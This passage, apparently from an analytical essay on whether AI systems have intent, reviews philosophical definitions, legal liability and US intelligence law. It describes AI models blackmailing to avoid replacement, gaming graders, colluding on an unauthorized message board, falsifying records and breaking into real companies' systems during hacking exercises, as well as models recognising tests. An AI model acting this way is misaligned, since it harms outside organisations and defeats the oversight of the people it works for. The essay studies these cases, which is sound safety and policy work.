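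This definition identifies what an agent means to influence, but not which result it is aiming for. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent for particular outcomes. An agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too. The surgeon does not intend the patient's death, because withholding surgery would also lead to it and the surgeon still prefers to operate.

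Their full version compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation:

E<sub>π</sub>[*U*] ≤ E<sub>π̂</sub>[*U* with *Y* fixed as under π in the situations *W*]

Here π is the agent's actual policy, π̂ is an alternative policy, *U* is utility and E is expected value. *Y* is a set of outcomes that includes the one in question. Both *Y* and *W* must be as small as possible, which excludes side effects and anything that would have happened regardless.

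Ward and colleagues say this fixes a problem with another definition in the 2018 paper, of the outcomes an agent intends to bring about. Suppose a video app's algorithm gains whenever someone keeps watching, and gains most when a viewer falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot cause. They say the 2018 definition implies that the algorithm intends only for the viewer to fall asleep with the app running. Under their own definition, it intends the viewing that its recommendations produce, but not the sleep.

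In practice, nobody can simply look up an AI system's utilities and beliefs. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioral test, in which an outcome was intended if

Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M* with the outcome guaranteed)

where *M* is the agent's environment and Γ(*M*) is the policy it adopts there. The tester guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that this agrees with their main definition if the agent always adopts the best available policy and switches only when it gains by doing so. No real system is that consistent, so the test gives evidence of intent rather than proof.

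The test can also mislead. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, translated French instructions for making an explosive when asked to, but refused when the prompt added that the user already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives. The added sentence might have revealed what the text was about, in which case the teaching was unintended. Or it might have changed how the model weighed being helpful against avoiding harm, in which case the teaching may have been intended. The tester meant to change one fact about the situation, but also changed the text that the model was responding to.

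### The end, the means and the side effect

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to finish a report on supplier costs. The figures are in a confidential contract that the agent can open, but the company has told it not to copy the contract. The agent copies the contract into its working folder, takes out the figures and finishes the report. All forty employees in the office can read that folder, so they can now see the contract.

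Say the finished report is worth 10 to the agent and the effort of copying subtracts 1, so copying is worth 9 overall. The alternative is to skip the copying and carry on with the rest of the task.

| What we guarantee | Value of not copying | At least 9? | What the outcome was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No | |
| The report gets finished | 10 | Yes | The end |
| The figures are in the working folder | 10 | Yes | A means |
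| Forty employees can read the contract | 0 | No | A side effect |

The agent intended to finish the report and to get the figures, but not to expose the contract. We can test whether getting the figures was an end or only a means by cancelling the report and leaving the figures within easy reach. If the agent ignores them, getting them was only a means of finishing the report.

We can predict how the agent will respond to a safeguard by asking whether the safeguard blocks a means or a side effect. If the company restricts who can read the working folder, the exposure stops and the agent carries on, because it never needed forty readers. If the company blocks copying, the agent still needs the figures and may retype them or get them from another program. Blocking a means can therefore cause what the homeland security field calls threat shifting, while preventing a side effect usually doesn't.

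Whether an agent intended an outcome depends on how we describe the outcome. If the company's rules define any copy outside the original folder as a security breach, then the copy and the breach are the same event, and nobody can guarantee one without the other. Ward and colleagues handle this by judging intent from the agent's own view of the situation. In one example, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He does not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he doesn't know it is his uncle. Similarly, if nothing in the agent's processing connected the copy with the rule, it intended the copy but not the breach. Here, someone had told the agent not to copy, so an investigator would want to know whether it behaves differently without that instruction.

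The law would not necessarily excuse the exposure. Someone who bombs a plane to collect insurance may not want to kill the passengers but knows that they will die, which lawyers call indirect intent. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intent, which requires that the agent want the outcome, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### Harm as a means

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from being changed, unless their designers took steps to prevent it, because doing these things is useful for almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it instrumental convergence. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a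 very capable system could have goals we would not approve of.

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. It succeeds 90 percent of the time if it stays on, and never if someone switches it off. If there is an even chance that someone will switch it off, its chance of success is 45 percent. Disabling the switch raises that to 90 percent. The calculation would be the same if the goal were to cure a disease. By Ward and colleagues' definition, a robot that disables the switch for this reason intends to avoid shutdown, just as it intends to get the coffee beans.

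The argument shows that avoiding shutdown would be useful to the robot, but not that the robot will try to avoid it. Ward and colleagues similarly distinguish an incentive to control something from an intention to control it. An agent has an incentive if the best policy would benefit from the control, and an intention if it chose its policy because of that benefit. Either one requires that the agent's decision can affect the outcome and that the outcome can affect the agent's utility. Engineers can therefore rule out the intention if either link is missing, but if both are present, they still have to check whether the agent has it.

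The argument also assumes that the system pursues results fairly consistently and looks far enough ahead to see what would help. A robot has no reason to protect itself if it considers only its next movement, or if it values obeying a shutdown command more than fetching the coffee. Whether these assumptions hold depends on what training has produced, so the argument is stronger for some systems than for others.

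A system that has intent can choose to do harm without any hostility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss two well-known cases that show this. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the first case, the man's death is a side effect, because the diversion would save the five even if he weren't there. In the second, the side track loops back toward the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits him. Whoever diverts the trolley in this case needs it to hit the man, but may still wish him no harm beyond that.

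An AI system that disables monitoring software because the software blocks its task needs its operators not to see what it is doing. If they repair the software, the system has the same reason to disable it again, so they should expect more trouble than from a side effect. But unlike a hostile actor, the system has no reason to interfere once the operators change the task so that monitoring no longer blocks it.

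### Judging AI without asking about intent

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, think the law can avoid most of these questions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that current AI programs don't have intentions the way humans do, and that this creates a loophole. If a law applies only to people who act with a certain intention, a company might escape liability by having a program do the same thing.

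They propose two remedies, both familiar from other parts of the law. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Courts could also apply objective standards, judging whether conduct met a required level of care regardless of what anyone was thinking. Either way, responsibility falls on the people and companies that design, train, host or use the program. For instance, a company that replaces a human financial adviser with an AI program would owe its clients the same high standard of care as before.

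In American defamation law, for example, a public figure who sues has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If someone asks a language model to list a politician's crimes and it makes some up, Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask what the model knew. They would instead ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the model and filtering its output, much as a court would with a defective product. But a person who used the model to produce a smear and then published it would still be judged by their own intentions.

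Ayres and Balkin also explain that one reason human intentions matter in law is to protect liberty. If people could be punished for speech they had no idea was threatening, some would keep quiet about things they have every right to say. An AI program has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear of a lawsuit, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

Gervais and Nay cite this position as an example of "metaphysical denial." They argue that judges infer legal intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, so it was never simply a matter of someone's inner state. In their view, courts should ask when it makes sense to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The two papers disagree less in practice than that label suggests, since Ayres and Balkin would also let courts ascribe intentions to AI programs, and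 both papers make humans responsible for what the programs do.

A more practical difficulty is that AI agents do things their makers didn't expect. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, warns that developers may call a harm unforeseeable because the system caused it in a new or obscure way, and argues that accepting this excuse would misplace responsibility. There may also be nobody to hold responsible. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, who notes that the law has long controlled nonhuman legal persons through human officeholders who can be questioned and prosecuted. An AI agent sometimes acts with no identifiable human in that role, which is a problem for a proposal that depends on finding one.

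*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law. This could prevent some harms that liability would only compensate for afterward, but it requires developers to control what their systems are disposed to do, and the developers of a misaligned system have failed to do that.

The presumption that Ayres and Balkin propose is also a poor guide to what a system will do. In the copied contract case, it was foreseeable that people in the office would be able to read the file, so a court could presume that the agent intended to expose it, and the supplier could recover its losses from the company. A security officer who made the same presumption would watch for further attempts to spread the contract. The agent is not trying to spread it, but it may well copy another confidential file the next time a report needs figures.

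## Do today's AI systems show intent by those tests?

An agent that copies a forbidden contract to finish a report is choosing means to an end, which is one mark of a plan. A system with a plan should also adjust when circumstances change. If the aim belongs to the system rather than to one set of instructions, the system should keep that aim across different situations. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested AI models for these marks, and two AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organizations' computers.

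### Blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known constructed test is "Agentic Misalignment", which Anthropic published in June 2025. It put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company and gave them a goal, such as promoting American industry. From the emails, each model learned that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs. The rate was 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

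When the researchers then removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals, the models carried on with their ordinary work. Either the threat of replacement or the conflict alone led some models to do harm. This comparison is close to Ward and colleagues' behavioral test, and by that standard, the models used blackmail as a means of avoiding replacement or protecting the goal.

In passages reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic described the results in terms of intent, attributing the harmful behavior to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error. It also wrote that it knew of no such case in real use at the time, and acknowledged that the scenarios left the models few other options and put the threat and the leverage unusually close together. A model that had learned how such stories usually go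 might write the blackmail because it fits the story.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compared such research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. In one of those attempts, the psychologist Herbert Terrace trained a chimpanzee called Nim to use signs, but later concluded from videotapes that Nim had mostly been responding to his teachers' prompts. Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming, and warn against attributing human traits too readily, relying on anecdotes, and working without a clear theory of what would count as scheming.

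That criticism is most damaging to studies that rest on a few striking transcripts. It is less damaging to the blackmail test, which compared conditions, because a model that blackmailed at random would also have done so when it had no motive. But the comparison can't rule out the story explanation, since a model playing out a story would also have no reason to blackmail if the story gave it no motive. The distinction may not matter for forecasting what a model would do in a similar situation, but it does matter for claiming that the model has an aim of its own.

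Newer models misbehaved much less in the same scenarios. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report from September 2025, gave rates close to zero. However, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When the researchers suppressed internal activity associated with that recognition, misbehavior sometimes increased, so the low rates were partly due to the model suspecting a test.

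### Serving the user or the grader

A model that serves its user and one that seeks high grades can look the same in training. Højmark and colleagues from the AI safety organization Apollo Research and from OpenAI tried to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They reasoned that a model seeking high grades should change its behavior when its beliefs about the grader change.

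Changing only those beliefs isn't enough. In the paper's example, researchers teach a model that the grader prefers one way of writing a repeated calculation in code, and the model starts writing it that way. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that the user would like the same thing. The researchers therefore taught the model that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted the opposite, and checked whose preference it followed.

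They instilled these beliefs by further training on invented documents that presented them as fact. Writing the beliefs into the test question instead could have revealed that it was a test. The researchers think the method could also measure other dispositions that are hard to study because models recognize tests.

They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single training run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. This is good evidence of the second mark, because the models adjusted their behavior to a changed belief about what would be rewarded. It also suggests that training can strengthen an aim nobody wanted. The result doesn't show how strong that aim would be in a released model with safety training, or whether the model would do anything drastic for a better grade.

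### Do models have stable preferences?

If a model holds the same aim across situations, its choices should be consistent. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested for this by repeatedly asking models to choose between two outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving a number of lives, and then trying to explain all the choices with a single scale of value.

Their statistical model gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ<sub>x</sub> and a variance σ<sub>x</sub>², which allows for some inconsistency. The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is then

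P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If *x* is worth 1 on average, *y* is worth 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time. A model with no stable preferences would fit such a scale badly. It might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

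Larger models fitted better. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of the sets of choices examined formed such a cycle. The largest models also picked the outcome with the highest estimated utility more than 60 percent of the time when answering open-ended questions. Some of the values were ones no developer would have chosen. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that lives in Pakistan were worth more than lives in China, and lives in China more than lives in the United States.

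Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell challenged that last kind of finding in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). Mazeika and colleagues had made the model choose between two outcomes. When Khan and colleagues let GPT-4o answer that it had no preference, it mostly did. They also found that small changes in how a question was presented could change the values a model seemed to express. A forced choice can make a slight preference look like a firm ranking, and that ranking can be consistent even if the model would never act on it.

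The study therefore supports the modest claim that larger models answer questions about value more consistently. That is some evidence for the third mark, but having consistent preferences is different from planning to act on them.

### Systematic failures and random ones

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied failures instead of preferences. When a model does something its developers didn't want, it may be consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or it may be behaving erratically, which the researchers compare to an industrial accident. In threat assessment terms, consistent pursuit of a wrong goal looks more like a threat, and erratic failure more like a hazard.

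To separate the two, they ran each model on the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". At 0, the model always goes wrong in the same way, and near 1, nearly all of its error is inconsistent.

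One of their tasks was repairing software. They scored each automatic test of the repair as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The arithmetic for a single test is as follows.

| Runs that fail | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 percent | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 percent | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repair and questions about safety. In every case, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions. This could have been because harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long and short attempts were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer ones were less consistent.

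Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but about equally or less consistent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers took this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

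Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number averaged. But averaging can't undo a file deletion, even if the agent left the file alone in nine other runs.

The researchers concluded that advanced AI systems will fail more often by behaving erratically than by pursuing a stable wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A superhuman system that almost never erred could count as highly incoherent if its few errors varied. The critique also notes that in another family of models, Gemma 3, inconsistency fell as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions. A reply on the paper's behalf agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results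 mean for alignment.

This matters for intent because, as the table shows, error-incoherence can't distinguish an agent that slips at random from one that occasionally does something harmful for a consistent reason. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence is the share of runs that pass. If the insurance company repeated one night's work many times and its agent deleted records in 1 percent of the runs, the error-incoherence would be 99 percent, even if the agent made every deletion in order to pass the check.

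In reply to a related objection, Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, said that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias because it would consistently achieve an outcome that its developers didn't want. That is right for a schemer that acts every time it gets the same task, but one that acted in one run out of ten would be in the bottom row of the table.

Other critics questioned the result about long reasoning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible. The extra inconsistency would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that it combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

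The paper also acknowledges a limit. It divides bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers wanted. Its authors believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which had clear correct answers, but they worry that it would come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. A model that has learned to value passing a test over doing the job would show this second kind of bias.

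### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability with a set of exercises called ExploitGym and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

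Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote while reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

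The agents' actions formed a long chain of means and ends. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve in the required way. They had found the correct answers by a shortcut, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check their method. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, allowing for several motives per agent. It found that 97 were interested in information about the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents.

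The agents were wrong about the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer checked only the answer, so the intrusion gained the agents nothing. This doesn't rule out intent, since a person who burgles an office for a document that isn't there still intends to find it. The mistake also helps identify the agents' aim, because it explains why they kept going after they had the correct answers.

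They also adjusted to what they found. One agent that coordinated many others hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software in the exercises, and it assigned agents to look for a link. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. We would expect this if the break-in was a means to an end, since an agent that wanted to damage Hugging Face would have had no reason to lose interest then.

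Some agents took on an aim that nobody had assigned. They risked failing their own exercises by running experiments to get information for the others. One with a very large remaining budget considered ending its run for this purpose and, under pressure from other agents, wrote "Sacrifice rational." By then it believed its own chances might already be near zero, so it may not have thought it was giving up much. Even so, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to make the sacrifice. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in some settings, and it believes the unauthorized communication began as an extension of that training.

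The agents often recognized that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Another asked the group for permission to email a dataset's owner, but dropped the idea when a second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). Such objections seldom stopped the attack, but they are hard to explain if the agents were seeking harm for its own sake.

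The evidence on concealment is mixed. About 7 percent of the records contained small-scale falsifications, in which an agent made the record differ from what it had done. The agents were testing ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

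The models did not pursue the aim equally in every setting. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT service. The exercises themselves also mattered. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. But the disposition didn't come entirely from the exercises. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and training had rewarded some of them.

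Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the records, though that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made errors and may have described the agents' reasoning too charitably, and they did not have time to check the classification of the 100 agents closely. The main sequence of events is well documented, but the exact share of each motive is much less certain.

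### Four break-ins by Claude models

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth. In each case, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information as part of a hacking exercise. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

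Anthropic's first report relied partly on what the models had written about their situation, and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It instead attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

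In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and through one of them the model reached a security company's live database. It repeatedly wrote that all this was simulated. Anthropic then showed fresh copies of the same model the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly stated that the system was real following only about 1 in 100 of its actions.

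To find out what the behavior depended on, Anthropic edited the records of three incidents and let the models continue from chosen points.

| Model | Anthropic's change | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added stronger signs that the systems were real | More often wrote that they might be real, but acted against them about as often |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the system was on the public internet | Never continued by its original route, though it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of runs |
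| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added evidence that the company was real | Acted against it in 67 percent of runs, compared with 69 percent without the change |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice forbidding access | Acted against it in 23 percent of runs, mostly by only reading data |
| Internal research model | Offered a way to give up without penalty | Gave up in every run within four turns of losing its assigned target |

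Claude Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the company's name was nearly the same as the fictional target's, and it almost never checked. A notice forbidding access made a large difference because it contradicted that assumption. The internal research model broke into other systems to finish an exercise that it could not otherwise end, and it stopped once it could do so without penalty. The model in the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had tried to give up eight times, but an error in the test software kept it from stopping.

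Claude Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. Clues that it was on the real internet changed what it wrote more than what it did, so its stated belief that it was in a simulation may not have guided its actions. It acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time when the researchers told it that the operators would not read its answer, up from 13 percent. Anthropic's tools for examining its internal activity found weak signs of unstated doubt. None of this shows that it knowingly lied, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was aware of misleading anyone.

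Its behavior also depended on how recently someone had reminded it of the rules. It stopped immediately in 90 percent of runs when a message limiting the exercise to the named systems was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns had followed the message. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, where the model continues a course of action largely because it has already begun. In Bratman's account, a person with a plan also resists reconsidering it, but does so because the plan still serves a purpose. Momentum could make a system persist without any such reason.

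In all four cases, Anthropic found that the models pursued only the exercises they had been given and did not try to conceal what they did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separately describes an incident that those findings do not cover. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions.

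### When a model recognizes the test

A behavioral test is useful only if the system behaves the same way outside the test. In the 2025 blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it wrote that it was in an evaluation. A tester with an unconvincing scenario would have underestimated the danger.

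The error can also go the other way. After its incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated some part of the situation as fake, so newer models may be doing something closer to playing a game than attacking a company. The automated tester was also trying to provoke misbehavior, which probably raised all three rates.

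Suppose a model recognizes the test in 80 percent of test runs and does harm in 5 percent of all runs. If it never does harm when it recognizes the test, all the harm comes from the other 20 percent of runs, where its rate must be 25 percent. If it does harm only when it recognizes the test, its rate is 6.25 percent in those runs and zero in the rest. The same test result is therefore consistent with a rate of 25 percent or zero in situations the model takes to be real.

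Separating the runs by what the model writes about its surroundings may not solve this, because those statements may be unreliable. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated when they were real, and its actions changed little when it began to write that they might be real. A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. So a system could be dangerous despite a low rate on a realistic-looking test, or safe despite a high rate on an obvious one.

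Comparisons within a test are more reliable than overall rates. If adding a notice forbidding access cuts attacks from 69 to 23 percent, the notice affected the behavior, even if the rates would differ elsewhere. The 2026 break-ins provide evidence that simulations can't, because the systems and the damage were real. But all of them happened during hacking exercises with reduced safeguards, not in ordinary use, and in the Claude cases the models had been told that everything was simulated.

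### Expected action, plan and hostility

Today's systems meet the first sense of intent, expected action, in some circumstances. Given an impossible task, a long time to work on it and weak safeguards, some models will break into systems they have no permission to enter. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack on Hugging Face joined in. This evidence doesn't show how often models would do this in ordinary use, where impossible tasks may be less common and companies apply more safeguards, but large-scale monitoring could. A forecaster should lower the estimate sharply if monitoring showed that models nearly always stopped when they met an impossible task, but could treat the exercises as a fair guide if models broke rules about as often in ordinary use.

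Some systems also show intent in the second sense, having a plan, within a single task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up work, pursued intermediate goals for days and abandoned approaches that didn't help. Random error can't explain that, even though individual agents often got in each other's way. There is weaker evidence that a system carries the same unassigned aim from one task to another. The best candidates for such an aim are the tendency to side with the grader in the o3 experiment and the willingness of OpenAI's agents to help one another. Both could be general dispositions left by training, without any long-term project behind them.

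The case for a lasting plan would be much stronger if a model steered toward the same outcome in unrelated tasks, an outcome that no one had assigned, and gave up success at those tasks to reach it, all without clues that it was being tested. Finding an internal state that the behavior depends on would strengthen the case further. If small changes in wording made the supposed aim disappear, that would count against a lasting plan.

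There is no good evidence of the third sense, hostility. The models that did harm used it to achieve something else, such as avoiding replacement, learning about a scorer or finishing an exercise. When Anthropic offered its internal research model another way out, the model took it. Neither investigation described an agent that gave something up just to make a victim worse off. This doesn't show that models would never do so, because the blackmail test and the break-ins all gave them some other reason to act. A better test would offer a model two equally effective ways to finish a task, one of which hurt someone, and then make the harmful one slightly harder. If the model still chose it across many different tasks and victims, that would be better evidence of hostility than any of the 2025 and 2026 cases.

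## Does it matter that no foreign power directs the system?

No foreign government directed the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, or the Claude models that entered real companies' systems. This makes little difference to a forecast of what such a system will do next, but it matters more for which officials may investigate, what legal powers they have and which remedies could work.

Suppose an American company trains a model on American computers, and the Defense Department uses it as an agent to plan deliveries of spare parts. To meet a deadline, the agent copies classified maintenance records to an unclassified server. Nobody told it to do this, and no outsider has tampered with the agent.

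### Foreign intelligence and a domestic system

Under the National Security Act of 1947, as it stands in the U.S. Code's *§3003. Definitions* (2023), foreign intelligence covers only foreign governments, organizations and persons, and international terrorism, which Congress added in October 2001. Counterintelligence covers protection against international terrorism, and against spying, sabotage and assassination done for a foreign government, organization or person. The parts agent fits neither definition, because the company, the computers and the customer are all American.

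Suppose a model escapes from a test at a Chinese company, and nobody in China wanted it to. Information about the escape could still count as foreign intelligence under the US definition, because that definition lists capabilities, intentions and activities as alternatives. An agency could study the Chinese system without first showing that anyone meant harm. The parts agent therefore falls outside the definition because it isn't foreign, not because it lacks intent. By the same reasoning, an American company's runaway model is a foreign matter for Australian agencies that collect intelligence on organizations outside Australia.

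American law also has a broader term, national intelligence. Since 2004 it has covered information from any source, inside or outside the country, that concerns more than one agency and involves threats to the United States, weapons of mass destruction or "any other matter bearing on" national or homeland security. The parts agent would probably qualify if other agencies used the same model. But the definition alone doesn't give anyone the power to collect information. An analyst could write a report on the agent from whatever the company and the Defense Department chose to share, but forcing the company to hand over its training records would require another law.

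Domestic security services elsewhere have wider remits. Britain's Security Service Act 1989 tasks MI5 with protecting national security, particularly against espionage, terrorism and sabotage, and does not require that a threat have a foreign sponsor. MI5 could investigate the London bombers although they were British citizens. Australian law lets ASIO investigate sabotage whether it originates in Australia or abroad. An AI system that damaged a power station might come under either law, but sabotage ordinarily implies that someone meant to cause damage, so the question of intent would remain.

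In the United States, the police and regulators can still act. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It adds that the government had no oversight of models that companies use only internally, and so no established way for its security experts to assess them. It proposes mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including those involving internal models, and amending a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information to cover misalignment too. A duty to report applies once an incident has happened, so nobody has to decide first whether the system was an adversary.

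### The lone-wolf provision

Congress has previously dropped the requirement of a foreign sponsor for human suspects. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, lets the government ask a special court for permission to watch foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. The U.S. Code's *Sec. 1801. Definitions* (2006) defines foreign powers to include foreign governments and political organizations and any "group engaged in international terrorism." A terrorist acting alone is not a group, so investigators had to connect a suspect to a group.

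This requirement held up an FBI investigation in August 2001, after Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen, alarmed the staff of a Minnesota flight school. Immigration officers detained him, and FBI agents in Minneapolis wanted to search his laptop. Officials at FBI headquarters thought they could not tie him to a foreign power, so they never applied to the court. Moussaoui later pleaded guilty to conspiring with al-Qaeda. Reviews after the September 11 attacks criticized headquarters for reading the requirement too strictly, so better legal advice might have solved the problem.

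In December 2004 Congress changed the law anyway. The new lone-wolf provision let the court treat a foreigner who engages in international terrorism, or prepares for it, as the agent of a foreign power, without evidence of a link to any group. Justice Department officials later said it might cover a suspect who becomes radical alone, from material on the internet, or one who breaks with a terrorist group and carries on without it. Critics replied that the foreign link was the justification for easier surveillance rules than in criminal cases, and that investigators could seek an ordinary wiretap against someone acting alone. Justice Department officials repeatedly told Congress that they had never used the provision. It lapsed on March 15, 2020, except for investigations already under way.

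The provision shows that a legislature can define a threat without requiring a sponsor, but it would be a poor model for a law on AI because it still requires intent. Under FISA, international terrorism means violent or dangerous acts that appear intended to coerce or intimidate a population or a government, and the parts agent was not trying to coerce anyone. A 2008 amendment is a closer model. It covers foreigners who engage in the international spread of weapons of mass destruction, again without requiring a sponsor, and it depends on how dangerous the activity is, whatever the person hopes to achieve.

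Under 50 USC 1801, both provisions apply to "any person other than a United States person." An AI system is not an American citizen, but a court would have to decide whether it is a person. Even if the court said yes, watching the system would mean reading what its users type, and many of those users are Americans with privacy rights. The government can avoid this problem when the developer agrees to search its own logs, so a new surveillance power would matter mostly when a developer refused.

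### Insiders who mean no harm

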